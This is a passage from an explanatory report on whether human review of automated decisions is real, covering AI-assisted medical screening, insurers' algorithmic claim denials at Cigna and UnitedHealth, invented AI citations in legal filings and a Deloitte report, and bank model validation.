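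This comparison of two periods had no control group of doctors who never used AI. The later patients may have had fewer adenomas, or doctors may have had less time for each of them. Once AI was available, the patients examined without it may also have differed from those examined with it. Sánchez therefore sees the result as a reason for further research, not as proof of how large or lasting such losses are. Wang and Baiocchi propose a staggered trial, in which different doctors gain or lose the AI at different times. Such a trial could separate lost skill from these other causes.

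MASAI offers some indirect reassurance that using AI did not quickly weaken radiologists' own reading. Before each session, the radiologists rolled a die to decide whether to read scans with or without AI, so the same people read for both groups. If their own reading had weakened, they should have found fewer cancers in the standard group, where they read without AI, and the AI would have looked better than it was. Their detection rate in that group was 5.1 per 1,000 among the first 80,000 women in the trial and 5.0 in the full trial, about the same as the programme's usual rate.

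Because the trial assigned scans at random, radiologists kept practising without AI. A programme that used AI for every scan would lose that practice, but regular sessions without AI could preserve some of it. Radiologists would still need the skill in routine screening, since the AI failed to score 0.7% of scans in the trial's AI group. Lång and colleagues also warn that good trial results could lead to over-reliance as radiologists come to see the AI as safe.

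### What lenders and insurers would need for a similar test

MASAI could randomise women after their scans because the images were standard. One type of machine took two views of each breast, and the hospital's software assigned the scan to a group without the woman or the radiographer knowing which. Loan files are less uniform. An officer may learn about the lawsuit by asking the bakery's owner a good question, so sending the file to a different officer can change the evidence as well as the judgement.

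Screening also reveals both false alarms and missed cancers. Biopsies show which recalled women have cancer, and the cancer registry later identifies many of those whom radiologists wrongly cleared. To learn about both kinds of error, a lender would have to lend to a random sample of the applicants it normally refuses. In claims work, a patient whose insurer refuses to pay may never have the treatment, and no medical test can show whether a policy covers it. The insurer also saves money when it wrongly refuses a claim, while a screening radiologist has no obvious reason to prefer clearing a patient.

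Lenders and insurers could copy the trial's safeguards more easily. A person read every scan, and the designers decided in advance that they could halt the trial if detection fell to 3 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with the usual 5. A lender that reduces human review could likewise decide in advance to stop if defaults or successful complaints reach a certain rate.

A bank using AI risk scores to assign human reviewers would have to choose its cases differently from a screening programme. In screening, a missed cancer is most likely among women with high scores, so programmes can assign readers by score. But if a bank lends only when the chance of default is below 10%, an applicant with a 60% chance is easy to refuse. The doubtful applications are those near 10% and those where the AI had little information, so a bank that sent its highest scores to a second officer would spend her time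 on the wrong applicants.

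## Health-insurance denials and disputed medical review

Many American states require a doctor to review a claim before a health insurer refuses it on medical grounds. The doctor usually works for the insurer, which keeps the money if the doctor approves a wrongful refusal. In two separate lawsuits, patients claim that software made these decisions at Cigna and UnitedHealth and that doctors at most signed them. Neither case has reached trial.

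### Cigna's PxDx list

Nick van Terheyden, a doctor in Maryland, had a blood test in 2021 that confirmed a vitamin D deficiency. Cigna refused to pay the $350 bill because it considered the test medically unnecessary. In 2023 ProPublica and The Capitol Forum traced the refusal to PxDx, short for "procedure-to-diagnosis", a list of the tests and treatments that Cigna accepts for particular illnesses. Software flags claims that don't match the list. The system is more than a decade old and much simpler than the risk scores that banks and screening programmes use.

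According to internal records that ProPublica reviewed, Cigna's doctors denied over 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Former Cigna doctors said they signed denials in batches without opening the patient's file, and one said a batch of 50 took about ten seconds.

Cigna told ProPublica it was incorrect to say that PxDx lets doctors reject claims without examining them. It said the system speeds up payment for routine screenings and that it reviews claims only after treatment, so a refusal leaves the patient with a bill but does not stop care. In its answer to the lawsuit, Cigna (2025) denies that PxDx is an "algorithm".

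The reported caseloads left doctors little time to review claims. One Cigna doctor denied 121,000 claims in January and February 2022. If she had spent eight hours on every one of the 41 weekdays reviewing only those claims, she would have had 9.8 seconds for each. At the reported average of 1.2 seconds per claim, they would have taken her about 40 hours in total. Cigna would have needed 31 full-time doctors over those two months to give each of her claims five minutes.

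Cigna wanted such fast reviews because ordinary ones were expensive. Former executives told ProPublica that refusing a claim in the usual way, with a nurse and then a doctor, could cost a few hundred dollars, so Cigna paid many small claims instead. In 2014 it considered adding a nerve test to the PxDx list and estimated that it would refuse 17,800 more claims a year and save $2.4 million, or about $135 per claim. A $200 review of each claim would have cost more than it saved.

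Patients sued Cigna in a federal court in California in July 2023. In the parties' *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), they allege that Cigna's doctors used PxDx to deny thousands of claims at once "without meaningful medical review". Judge Dale Drozd ruled on Cigna's motion to dismiss in March 2025. He let some plaintiffs pursue claims for breach of fiduciary duty and unfair competition because Cigna required a doctor to evaluate the need for care, according to Courthouse News' *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims* (2025). Bloomberg Law's *Cigna Automated Claims Denial Lawsuit Gets Court's Go-Ahead* (2025) reports that he also found that none of the six plaintiffs had alleged enough facts to support a claim for denied benefits.

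The judge also accepted Cigna's argument that three of the six plaintiffs lacked standing to claim that PxDx had denied their treatment, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit*. This is a practical obstacle to challenging such a system, because a refusal letter signed by a doctor doesn't reveal how the doctor reached the decision.

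A *Joint Stipulation* (2026) of 12 August left two named plaintiffs in the California case. According to another *Joint Stipulation* (2026), filed later that month, Cigna had produced nearly 2.1 million pages of documents, and the parties were coordinating witness interviews with a second class action in Connecticut. The California court had not yet decided whether the doctors' review was adequate.

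### UnitedHealth's nH Predict

The UnitedHealth case concerns Medicare Advantage, in which private insurers provide the government's health cover for older people. Gene Lokken, aged 91, broke his leg and ankle in a fall at home, according to the Wisconsin Law Journal (2025). UnitedHealth later stopped paying for his care. His estate and other patients or their families say the company replaced doctors' judgement with nH Predict, a tool that estimates how long a patient will need nursing care.

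UnitedHealth describes a different process in its *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026). Its subsidiary naviHealth employs about 2,000 care coordinators, such as nurses and physical therapists, who can approve care but not refuse it. They send doubtful cases to about 122 doctors who serve as medical directors. nH Predict uses the records of similar patients to estimate how long a patient will stay and how much help they will need at home. Coordinators use these estimates to plan discharges and to help decide when to review whether care should continue. The company says that its doctors apply Medicare's criteria to each patient and do not rely on nH Predict to refuse care.

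According to the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026), a 2024 Senate investigation found that UnitedHealth's refusal rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. The increase warrants a closer look, but it doesn't establish that the additional refusals were wrong. Nor does it establish that nH Predict caused them, since naviHealth brought its own staff and procedures as well as the tool.

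In February 2025 Judge John Tunheim dismissed most of the claims against UnitedHealth because federal Medicare law overrides them, but he let two contract claims proceed. UnitedHealth's policy documents say that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" make coverage decisions, so the question is whether the company kept that promise. The court will not decide whether each patient was medically entitled to more care.

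The March 2026 order requires UnitedHealth to hand over documents about the purpose and use of nH Predict, how the company evaluated and paid the relevant staff, and what its internal AI review board did. UnitedHealth may withhold the source code and data, which will make it harder for the patients to test the tool's accuracy themselves. The order does not settle whether UnitedHealth used nH Predict to decide coverage.

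The court's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026), issued in May, gave the patients until 31 December to ask for class certification and required the case to be ready for trial by about 6 December 2027. These dates may be delayed, because on 1 September the judge extended one deadline and told the parties to propose changes to others, according to the court's *Minute Entry* (2026).

### How a doctor's review becomes nominal

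Review can become nominal when doctors have too many files, as the Cigna figures show, or when refusal is the default. Cigna used to pay for the nerve test unless someone objected. Once it added the test to the list, it refused claims that didn't match unless someone intervened. A doctor who agrees with 50 refusals can sign them together, but to disagree with one she has to find it and open the file. Even a little extra effort discourages corrections, as the data-labelling experiment showed. An American bank regulator has warned about reviewers who merely click "approve".

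At UnitedHealth, nH Predict's estimate provides a default date that can affect how soon and how often someone reviews whether a patient's care should end, even if a doctor never sees the estimate. If each review had a 5% chance of wrongly ending care, a patient who had four reviews would face a 19% risk. UnitedHealth says that coordinators use their clinical judgement to set the schedule and that Medicare requires periodic assessments anyway. The tool's effect therefore depends on how often coordinators depart from its dates.

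Targets can discourage staff from overriding an algorithm. According to InsuranceNewsNet's *Minnesota judge*, the news site STAT reported that UnitedHealth managers wanted staff to keep rehabilitation stays within 1% of the length that nH Predict projected. For a 20-day stay, 1% is less than five hours. If the target applied to the average stay, a coordinator who extended one patient's care would have to shorten another's. The patients' complaint also alleges that UnitedHealth disciplined and dismissed employees who departed from the projections, according to the Star Tribune's *Lawsuit alleging UnitedHealthcare used faulty AI to deny coverage advances*. UnitedHealth denies the patients' allegations. ProPublica found that doctors at Cigna received a monthly scorecard showing how quickly they had cleared PxDx cases.

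Alan Muney, the former Cigna executive whose team built PxDx, defended fast refusals to ProPublica, saying that the list identifies unnecessary or even harmful care and that everyone gains when health care costs less. If the list were almost always right, carefully reviewing every refusal would cost more than it was worth. But this is an argument for letting software apply a tested rule and telling patients so, and it doesn't justify a doctor's signature that leads them to believe someone considered their case.

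### Why appeals miss most errors

Van Terheyden appealed, and a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because his records showed no earlier vitamin D deficiency. He then went to an independent reviewer, who ruled in his favour seven months after the test. As a doctor, he was better able than most patients to argue his case, and few people would fight for seven months over $350. In an internal document, Cigna estimated that 5% of people would appeal a PxDx refusal.

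An insurer can profit from wrong refusals even if it loses every appeal. Suppose it wrongly refuses 100 claims of $350 each. Five patients appeal, all five win, and each appeal costs the insurer $300 to handle. It spends $1,500 on the appeals but keeps $33,250 from the other 95 claims. A company that looked only at its own costs would have little reason to fix the error.

The success rate of appeals is also a poor measure of how often refusals in general are wrong. The patients suing UnitedHealth allege that nH Predict has a 90% error rate, according to the Wisconsin Law Journal. They base this on the allegation that patients win more than 90% of appeals, but they also allege that only about 0.2% of policyholders appeal. If both figures were right, 10,000 refusals would lead to 20 appeals, of which 18 would succeed, and nobody would know how many of the 9,980 refusals that weren't appealed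 were wrong.

More generally, let a be the share of refusals that patients appeal and v the share of appeals they win. If the appeal decisions are correct, the share of all refusals that are wrong lies between

a·v and a·v + (1 − a)

With the alleged figures, the true rate could be anywhere from 0.18% to 99.98%. If 5% appealed and 80% of them won, the range would still be 4% to 99%. The true rate is probably below the reversal rate if patients with the strongest cases are the ones who appeal. But very ill patients may be unable to appeal even when their cases are strong.

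Even an appeal that succeeds quickly may protect a patient only briefly. UnitedHealth's *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026) confirms some of the dates in the patients' cases. Darlene Buckner appealed a refusal of nursing care on 16 November 2023 and won two days later. Frank Perry received notice on 10 May 2023 that his cover would end, and a reviewer overturned that decision on 13 May. He received another notice on 15 May, and both of his appeals against it failed. Jackie Martin did not appeal. UnitedHealth also argues that patients who did not complete the appeals process in time cannot sue, so a patient who misses an appeal may lose the chance to sue as well.

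Appeals are more useful when insurers treat them as a warning about the rule behind a refusal. The independent reviewer found that van Terheyden's test was justified because it confirmed the diagnosis. The same reasoning could apply to other patients whose first vitamin D test found a deficiency. An insurer that took the reversal seriously would look for refusals in those patients' cases and reopen them without waiting for an appeal.

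### Rules that require a clinician's decision

California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, bars software from denying, delaying or modifying care on grounds of medical necessity. A licensed doctor or another qualified health professional must decide, after considering the treating clinician's recommendation and the patient's medical history and individual circumstances. Insurers may still use AI, but the AI can't base its assessment solely on data about a group of patients. An Arizona law that took effect in July 2026 requires medical directors to use independent medical judgement and not to rely solely on anyone else's recommendation.

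These laws make it harder to defend a refusal that no clinician considered. But SB 1120 sets no minimum time per case, and a signature alone can't prove that a doctor considered the patient's history. California already required a "thorough, fair and objective investigation" of claims when Cigna's doctors were signing denials in batches. SB 1120 gives regulators a clearer rule, but to enforce it they would still need records of how doctors reached their decisions.

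State laws also leave large gaps because they generally can't regulate Medicare Advantage coverage decisions or health plans that employers fund themselves. Under federal guidance from February 2024, Medicare Advantage insurers may use software to predict how long a patient will need care after leaving the hospital, but they can't end that care based on the prediction alone. The dispute over nH Predict involves a similar issue, although the remaining claims against UnitedHealth concern its contracts.

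Traditional Medicare, which the government runs itself, is testing AI-assisted prior authorisation, in which a doctor seeks approval before treating a patient. The pilot, WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction), began in six states in January 2026 and covers selected treatments, such as skin substitutes and some knee surgery. Private contractors use AI to assess requests, but only a clinician with relevant expertise can refuse one. Doctors can resubmit a refused request as often as they like, or treat the patient first and have the claim reviewed before Medicare pays.

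The contractors receive a share of the money that Medicare saves, adjusted for the quality of their work. This gives them some of the same incentive as an insurer, because a wrong refusal that nobody challenges can count as a saving. Lower spending in the pilot states would not show that the contractors had refused the right treatments. Medicare would need independent clinicians to examine a random sample of refusals, including those that nobody resubmitted, and find out what happened to the patients.

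### Evidence that review is real

An insurer could test in several ways whether its doctors actually review the cases they sign. The easiest measure is time per case, which Cigna evidently recorded. But an average can hide cases that were barely reviewed. If a doctor signs 90 refusals in a second each and spends ten minutes on each of ten others, her average is about a minute. The insurer should report the whole distribution, along with how often doctors opened the patient's record.

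Override rates are harder to interpret. If doctors never reverse a refusal, either the software is almost perfect or nobody is checking it. A higher rate isn't necessarily reassuring either. Suppose the software proposes 1,000 refusals and 100 of them are wrong. Doctors could reverse 100 refusals, a rate of 10%, without correcting any of the wrong ones.

| Reviewer | Wrong refusals reversed | Correct refusals reversed | Override rate |
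|---|---|---|---|
| Reads the files | 60 of 100 | 10 of 900 | 7% |
| Reverses cases at random | 7 of 100 | 63 of 900 | 7% |
| Signs everything | 0 of 100 | 0 of 900 | 0% |

The insurer can tell the first two reviewers apart by planting errors. It adds old cases to a doctor's queue that independent reviewers have already found to be wrongful refusals. The evidence is still in the file, and the doctor's decision doesn't affect a real patient. Airport security similarly projects images of fictional weapons onto X-rays of luggage. If a doctor misses 30 planted errors in a row, the insurer can be 95% confident that she catches fewer than 10% of such errors. The insurer should also plant correct refusals, because otherwise a doctor could pass the test by reversing every refusal.

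Planted cases test the reviewing doctor, but an audit is needed to measure the errors that remain after her review. Doctors not employed by the insurer could re-examine 400 random refusals that patients never appealed. If they found 40 to be wrong, the error rate among unappealed refusals would be about 10%, give or take 3 percentage points. The argument about nH Predict's alleged 90% error rate lacks such an estimate.

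*The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, a perspective article by Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), recommends asking people to justify decisions in their own words. Writing a sentence about the patient's condition takes longer than clicking and gives an auditor something to compare with the file. But a doctor under time pressure could paste the same sentence into every case or have an AI write it.

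Authority is the hardest to measure. A doctor who notices that PxDx is wrongly refusing vitamin D tests should be able to suspend that entry on the list as well as pay the claim she is reviewing. An insurer can document this power by recording when doctors used it, how long the rule took to correct, and whether their performance ratings suffered. UnitedHealth must now hand over records about its AI review board and its staff's evaluations, which may show whether its doctors and coordinators had such power.

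## Invented citations in court filings and a government report

A doctor has to read a patient's file to know whether an insurer's refusal is right, but a lawyer can check in under a minute whether a case cited in a brief exists. Lawyers have still filed hundreds of briefs citing cases that a language model made up, and in 2025 the consulting firm Deloitte gave the Australian government a report with invented sources. In both law and consulting, a professional or a firm signs the work and answers for it.

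### How a model invents a source

A language model writes by predicting likely words, and legal citations have a very predictable form: two names, a volume number, the abbreviation of a series of law reports, a page, a court and a year. The model can produce all of these without having retained which case is on which page. Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris who keeps a database of such errors, gives much the same explanation in The Straits Times' *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026).

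One brief, for example, cited "Himmelstein v. Comcast" at page 49 of volume 908 of a federal series. Judge Katherine Polk Failla wrote in *Flycatcher Corp. Ltd v. Affable Avenue LLC* (2026) that this page belongs to an opinion upholding a criminal conviction. Anyone who had opened the page would have noticed the mismatch at once.

Models invent scientific studies in the same way. Maxim Topaz of Columbia University explains in CBS News' *AI is fabricating citations in biomedical studies, researchers find* that this happens when a writer states a fact and asks an AI for a source to support it. An AI app put a fake reference into one of Topaz's papers, and the reference got through several layers of peer review before an editor noticed it.

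Some tools search a database of real cases before they answer, which makes them less likely to invent one. But a 2025 study by Magesh and colleagues, cited in UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026), found that such legal research tools still went wrong 17–33% of the time, including when they described real cases incorrectly. Models have improved since then. UA.News' *New AI models have almost stopped inventing academic references* summarises an analysis, not yet peer reviewed, in which the newest models almost never invented a source. Many people still use older models, though, and checking every citation feels more like a waste of time as fakes become rarer.

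### What the lawyers had checked

In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a passenger sued an airline over a knee injury, and his lawyers cited six cases that ChatGPT had invented. Steven Schwartz did the research, and Peter LoDuca signed the brief without reading the cases. Schwartz asked ChatGPT whether one of the cases was real and accepted its answer that it was. Avianca's lawyers couldn't find the cases. When Judge P. Kevin Castel ordered copies, the two lawyers filed "opinions" that ChatGPT had also written. Castel fined them and their firm $5,000. According to Vaquill, a company that sells legal data, he found that they had acted in bad faith by consciously avoiding the truth and misleading the court.

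The English High Court heard two cases together in *Ayinde* (2025). In one, a barrister cited five non-existent cases in a housing dispute, and her instructing solicitors dismissed the council's questions about them as cosmetic. An earlier judge had ordered the barrister and the law centre to pay £2,000 each. In the other, a claim for about £89 million against a Qatari bank, 18 of the 45 cited cases did not exist. The client had done the research himself, and his solicitor had relied on it without checking.

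The High Court referred the lawyers to their regulators. It found that the barrister's conduct was serious enough for contempt proceedings but decided not to start them, partly because she was very junior and there were questions about her supervision. The judges also said that guidance alone was not enough and that the profession's leaders had to take practical steps.

Fake citations have continued to reach the English courts. Lee (2026), in *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, counted 100 suspected and confirmed cases in the UK by October 2026. A Guardian report quoted in *AI ‘hallucinations’ in court?* (2026) describes a senior crown prosecutor who cited a nonexistent case to the High Court, apparently taken from an AI answer to an internet search.

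### Heavier sanctions in 2026

In the Ninth Circuit case *Lnu v. Blanche* (2026), an immigration firm's brief cited two cases that did not exist, although the firm prohibited generative AI and required its brief writers, law graduates without a licence, to check their own citations. Neither Mike Sethi, the lawyer who signed the brief, nor his fellow lawyer William Rounds normally checked the writers' citations. No licensed lawyer had read the cases cited in the brief.

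The government's lawyers did not point out the fakes either. Rounds found them while preparing for a hearing, after the court had refused both sides' request to decide the case without one. Sethi then told the court that the fakes were typing errors and offered two real cases with similar names, but those cases did not support his argument. At the hearing, Rounds repeatedly denied that anyone had used AI, then conceded that it was possible.

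The lawyers' clients won the appeal, but the court fined each lawyer $2,500 and suspended both from practising before it for six months. It also ordered them to disclose any use of AI in their filings for two years, according to ABA Journal's *Attorneys' lack of candor over AI errors leads to stricter sanctions*. In *Matter of Mike Singh Sethi*, Judge Mullane (2026) explains that an immigration appeals board later imposed a matching suspension on Sethi.

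The client in *Flycatcher*, a company called Affable, fared worse. Its lawyer, Steven Feldman, filed a brief that cited at least 13 cases that did not exist and misquoted eight others. A co-defendant's lawyer found the errors and sent him a list. Feldman replied that he couldn't verify some citations because he had given up an expensive database subscription, and asked the other lawyer to check his corrected draft. He then filed two more documents with false citations, one of them a response to the judge's order to explain the first.

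Failla struck out Affable's filings and entered a default judgment, so Affable lost without a ruling on its defence. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Lawyer's Repeated Filings with AI Hallucinations Lead to Default Judgment Against Client* (2026) notes that Affable's remedy would now presumably be to sue Feldman for malpractice.

An Oregon family's dispute over a winery, *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, led to the largest bill. According to NWSidebar's *Parade of Horribles* (2026), three briefs contained 15 fake cases and eight invented quotations, and the court found that the lawyers had not tried to check them with a conventional citator, a service that tracks how later courts have treated a case. Vaquill's *AI Hallucination Sanctions* puts the total at $110,204.38, made up of a $15,500 penalty and the other side's fees. The court also dismissed the claims.

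In November 2026 the Supreme Court of Ohio suspended Arleesha Wilson indefinitely for citing fake AI-generated cases and for other misconduct. Court News Ohio's *Attorney Suspended for Fake AI Cases, Other Ethics Violations* (2026) reports that when a federal judge asked her for copies of four invented cases, she sent 1,395 pages of other cases. In an unrelated matter, former clients had won a $625,000 malpractice judgment against her. By her disciplinary hearing in March, she had paid none of the penalties courts had ordered, so suing a lawyer may do a client little good in practice.

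### What Charlotin's database counts

*Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reports that Charlotin's database contained 2,334 cases by 23 November 2026. The database covers decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on content invented by AI, along with some where AI use was only alleged. Many of the cases led to no more than a warning.

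Of the 1,492 American entries that Vaquill analysed in October, 885 concerned people representing themselves and 587 involved lawyers. The entries involving lawyers rose from 4 in 2023 to 14 in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 in the first nine months or so of 2026. A few entries concern officials. For a Georgia murder case, Charlotin lists both a prosecutor and a judge as responsible for false citations, and the state's Supreme Court vacated the trial judge's order.

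Robert reports that the number of cases fell from 462 in the first quarter of 2026 to 435 in the second and 376 in the third, which Charlotin attributes largely to better AI. But the drop may be partly due to delays. Recent decisions often concern older filings. Failla, for example, ruled more than seven months after Feldman's first brief. Charlotin also adds some decisions late. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) gave a worldwide total of 712 at the end of 2025. Subtracting Robert's 2026 figures from the new total leaves 944 cases from earlier years, so Charlotin has apparently added more than 200 of them since. The third-quarter count would have to grow by 23% to match the first.

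Charlotin does not think there are many cases, "all things considered". If American lawyers filed a million AI-assisted documents in 2026, the 361 entries would be 0.04% of them. If courts wrote about only one bad filing in 20, the true share would be 0.7%. Nobody knows how many AI-assisted documents lawyers file or what fraction of the bad ones courts write about. The database omits lawyers who check their citations properly and those whose fakes go unnoticed. The Volokh Conspiracy's *In One Day (Mar. 31), 17 U.S. Court Decisions* (2026) adds that judges don't always mention the fakes they spot, and that most decisions come from state trial courts, whose rulings are hard to search.

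To estimate the real rate, researchers would need to check filings that nobody had complained about. Topaz's team did this for biomedical papers. They checked 97.1 million references and found 4,046 fakes in 2,810 papers, according to The Decoder's *AI-hallucinated citations are creeping into papers that shape clinical guidelines, researchers warn*. The rate rose from about four fakes per 10,000 papers in 2023 to 56.9 in early 2026. A court could do a similar check on a random sample of briefs.

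### Deloitte's report for the Australian government

Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations paid Deloitte about A$440,000 to review the computer system that penalises unemployed people who miss their obligations. The report, published in July 2025, cited academic works that did not exist and attributed an invented quotation to a federal judge.

Christopher Rudge, a University of Sydney researcher who works on health and welfare law, noticed the problem when he saw that the report credited one of his colleagues with a book he had never heard of, on a subject outside her field. The report had already passed Deloitte's checks before delivery and the department's checks before publication. Neither set of checks required a reader with Rudge's knowledge, but a library search would have shown just as well that the book did not exist.

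In October the department published a corrected version, which disclosed that Deloitte had used a GPT-4o system licensed by the department. Deloitte agreed to repay the final instalment of its fee. The department said the findings and recommendations had not changed, but Rudge pointed out that Deloitte had replaced some single fake references with several real ones. He thought this suggested that the original claims were not based on any particular evidence. Replacing a false citation does not fix the analysis if the writer chose the conclusion before looking for evidence.

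Opposing lawyers have a reason to look for mistakes in a court filing, but a government report often has no such reader. The people most affected by the Deloitte report, who could lose their benefits, had little chance to check it, and the refund went to the department. Deloitte's embarrassment did not prevent similar errors at its rival KPMG, which Hale (2026) reported in June 2026 in *A major KPMG report on AI was found to be chock-full of...AI hallucinations*.

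### Whether a signature makes people check

Holding the signer responsible spares a court from having to establish which software wrote a sentence, because the lawyer breaks the rules by signing and filing it. In *Lnu*, the judges said they would treat a person's errors the same way. Sethi could not shift the blame to his brief writers. British rules similarly make named bank executives answer for their own areas.

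However, the signer may not expect to pay much. Suppose a brief cites 30 cases, and a lawyer whose time is worth $300 an hour needs four minutes to open and read the relevant part of each. The check costs her $600. If she considers only a possible fine, checking pays when

q × S > c

where q is the chance that the unchecked brief leads to a fine, S is the size of the fine and c is the cost of checking. Among American cases involving lawyers where Charlotin's data give an amount, the median is $3,000, according to Vaquill. With that fine, q would have to exceed 20%. With a bill as large as the one in *Couvrette*, it would only have to exceed about 0.5%. Nearly three-quarters of the entries involving lawyers give no significant amount at all, and only 116 of 587 record a professional sanction. Most lawyers also care about their clients and reputations, which the calculation leaves out.

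The harshest sanctions mainly punish what lawyers do after they are caught. The Ninth Circuit said that Sethi and Rounds might have received a lighter penalty if they had admitted the use of AI and apologised when they first corrected the brief. The prospect of a lighter penalty encourages honesty, which helps courts repair the damage, but it gives lawyers little extra reason to check citations before filing.

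In *AI Hallucination Cases*, the programmer Simon Willison (2025) recalls hoping that the publicity around *Mata* would protect other lawyers from the same mistake. American cases involving lawyers rose from 4 in 2023 to 361 in 2026, so the publicity did not stop them. Sanctions may still have some effect, since far more lawyers now use AI and the rate of such cases per AI-assisted filing may have fallen. Feldman kept filing false citations under a direct threat of sanctions, which is stronger evidence that sanctions don't deter lawyers like him, but their effect on other lawyers is unknown.

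### Checks before anyone signs

Software can already find the most obvious fake citations. Hicks (2026), in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, describes a free tool from the non-profit Free Law Project that compares every citation in a brief with more than 18 million real ones. If the check takes a lawyer ten minutes, it costs her $50 of her time, which is worthwhile if the risk of a $3,000 fine is at least 1.7%. The tool can't check whether a real case supports the argument. The table builds on Hicks's list of errors.

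| Error | Example | What can catch it |
|---|---|---|
| The source does not exist | "Eduardo v. Garland" in *Lnu* | Automatic lookup |
| The source lacks the quoted words | A sentence attributed to a 2001 case in *Lnu* | Searching the source's text |
| The source does not support the claim | Sethi's replacement cases | Reading the source |
| A later court has overturned the case | A precedent that no longer applies | A citator |
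| The argument harms the client | Conceding a point unnecessarily | A lawyer who knows the case |

The Ninth Circuit warned that misdescribed cases may do more harm in the long run than invented ones, because they are harder to notice. A lookup that finds every citation could make a brief seem more reliable than it is.

Automatic lookups can also be wrong. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026) estimates that there were at least 146,932 fake citations in 2025, in a collection of papers about as large as Topaz's. Yin included preprints, which journals have not reviewed, but the huge gap between the two studies' results suggests that the count depends heavily on how a check defines a fake. Someone also has to act on the findings. When Topaz's team finished its audit, publishers had done nothing about 98.4% of the affected papers.

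A second person who opens every source can catch the errors that software misses. Sethi's firm has hired a licensed lawyer to read every brief. In a Louisiana case described by The Straits Times, a law clerk caught invented quotations in a first draft. The lawyer then asked Claude, the AI that had written the draft, to fix them and filed the result without reading it. The judge found seven quotations that were false or misrepresented. A second reader therefore has to check the final version. No trial has measured how many errors such a check would prevent.

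Courts can't rely on their own staff to do this work instead. *Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026), a theoretical paper, argues that review stays meaningful only while V × L ≤ C, where V is the number of documents, L the time each one needs and C the reviewers' available time. If the total work grows by 30% a year, doubling the reviewers' time delays the shortfall by only 2.6 years. Naito has not tested the model on court data, but automatic lookups would reduce L, leaving judges and clerks more time to read the cited cases.

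Certification rules require lawyers to state that they have checked their filings. UNC Law Library describes a new state court rule under which filings must verify that the authorities they cite exist and are accurate. The federal Fifth Circuit considered a certification rule for AI but decided against it, according to Vaquill. Such a rule may remind careful lawyers to check, but a careless lawyer can sign the certification without checking. Los Angeles Times' *Attorneys used AI to write court filings, cited fake legal decisions* (2026) describes a California lawyer who assured a judge that he had "independently verified" his brief, then admitted that he couldn't confirm that one of the cases existed. He faced disciplinary charges, and the State Bar Court had not yet ruled on them.

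A record of each check is harder to sign without doing the checks. For every citation, the record could name the person who opened the source, link to the source in an official database and mark the passage that supports the claim. The link matters because the lawyers in *Mata* submitted copies of the cases they cited, but the copies came from ChatGPT. A partner could then open a few links before signing. A government department could ask for the same record before paying a consultant's final instalment.

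## Model checking in American banks and the 2026 guidance

A bank can't check a single estimate of default the way a lawyer can look up a case cited in a brief, so it has to test the model that produced the estimate. From 2011 to 2026, American banks organised this testing around SR 11-7, guidance from the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. In April 2026 regulators replaced it with looser guidance that covers neither generative AI, such as language models, nor AI agents, which plan and carry out actions such as payments. The OCC addressed these systems in November in a framework for its examiners that creates no new requirements.

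### Testing the model instead of the loan

SR 11-7 defines model risk as the harm that can follow when a bank acts on a wrong output or uses a sound model for the wrong purpose. Suppose the bakery's bank has built a statistical model that estimates a small business's chance of default, and the lending department wants to refuse every applicant whose estimate is above 10%.

The model first goes into the bank's inventory, a list of all models in use, under development or recently retired. The entry records who is responsible for the model, what data it uses and what it is for, in this case loans of up to $100,000 to local businesses. Without an entry, the people who test models might not know it exists, and a colleague could start using it for farm loans without anyone noticing.

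The model then goes through independent validation, which is testing by people who did not build it and do not profit from its use. The validator finds that the developers trained the model only on loans the bank had made, so it has little data on the kinds of applicant the bank used to refuse. She also builds a simpler model with five variables and reads the files where the two models' results differ most. Many of these files are for businesses less than two years old, whose accounts are too short to show a trend.

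Her findings matter only if someone has to act on them. The regulators called for "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by objective, well-informed people who can get a model changed. Effective challenge depends on incentives, competence and influence. A validator whose bonus depends on an early launch has the wrong incentives, and one who can only send a memo has too little influence. In either case the review would be nominal, much like a doctor's signature on a batch of insurance refusals. At this bank, the validator can forbid the lending department to use the score for businesses under two years old, so loan officers assess those businesses without it.

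Testing continues after launch. Eighteen months later, the validator looks at 1,000 borrowers whose estimated chance of default averaged 9%. The model implied about 90 defaults, but 120 borrowers have defaulted. If n is the number of loans, p the predicted rate, and defaults are independent, chance alone typically moves the count by about

√(n·p·(1 − p))

The standard deviation here is about 9 defaults, and the gap of 30 is more than three times as large, so the model probably underestimates risk. With only 100 loans, 12 defaults instead of 9 would have meant little. In practice a recession hits many borrowers at once, so she also checks whether other lenders' losses rose. If the model understates every applicant's risk by the same proportion, the bank has to refuse anyone who scores above 7.5% to keep its true limit at 10%. This test can't find good applicants whom the model wrongly refused.

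SR 11-7 also separated duties so that nobody checks their own work. The lending department owns the model and is responsible for how its officers use it. The risk function sets the rules for models, arranges validation and can restrict a model's use. Internal audit checks whether both did their jobs, but doesn't repeat the validator's tests. For example, it might search the loan records for young businesses that the lending department scored anyway. The regulators expected banks to review each model at least once a year.

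This kind of checking is cheap when spread over many decisions. If a validation costs $150,000 and the model then scores 15,000 applications, it costs $10 per application, the same as ten minutes of an officer's time at $60 an hour. A validator can find an error that recurs across thousands of files, which an officer reading them one at a time would probably miss. But the validator can't discover that the bakery's lawsuit is over, so the bank still needs the officer. It is hard to establish how much SR 11-7 improved lending, partly because examiners' findings about individual banks are confidential.

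### What the regulators relaxed in April 2026

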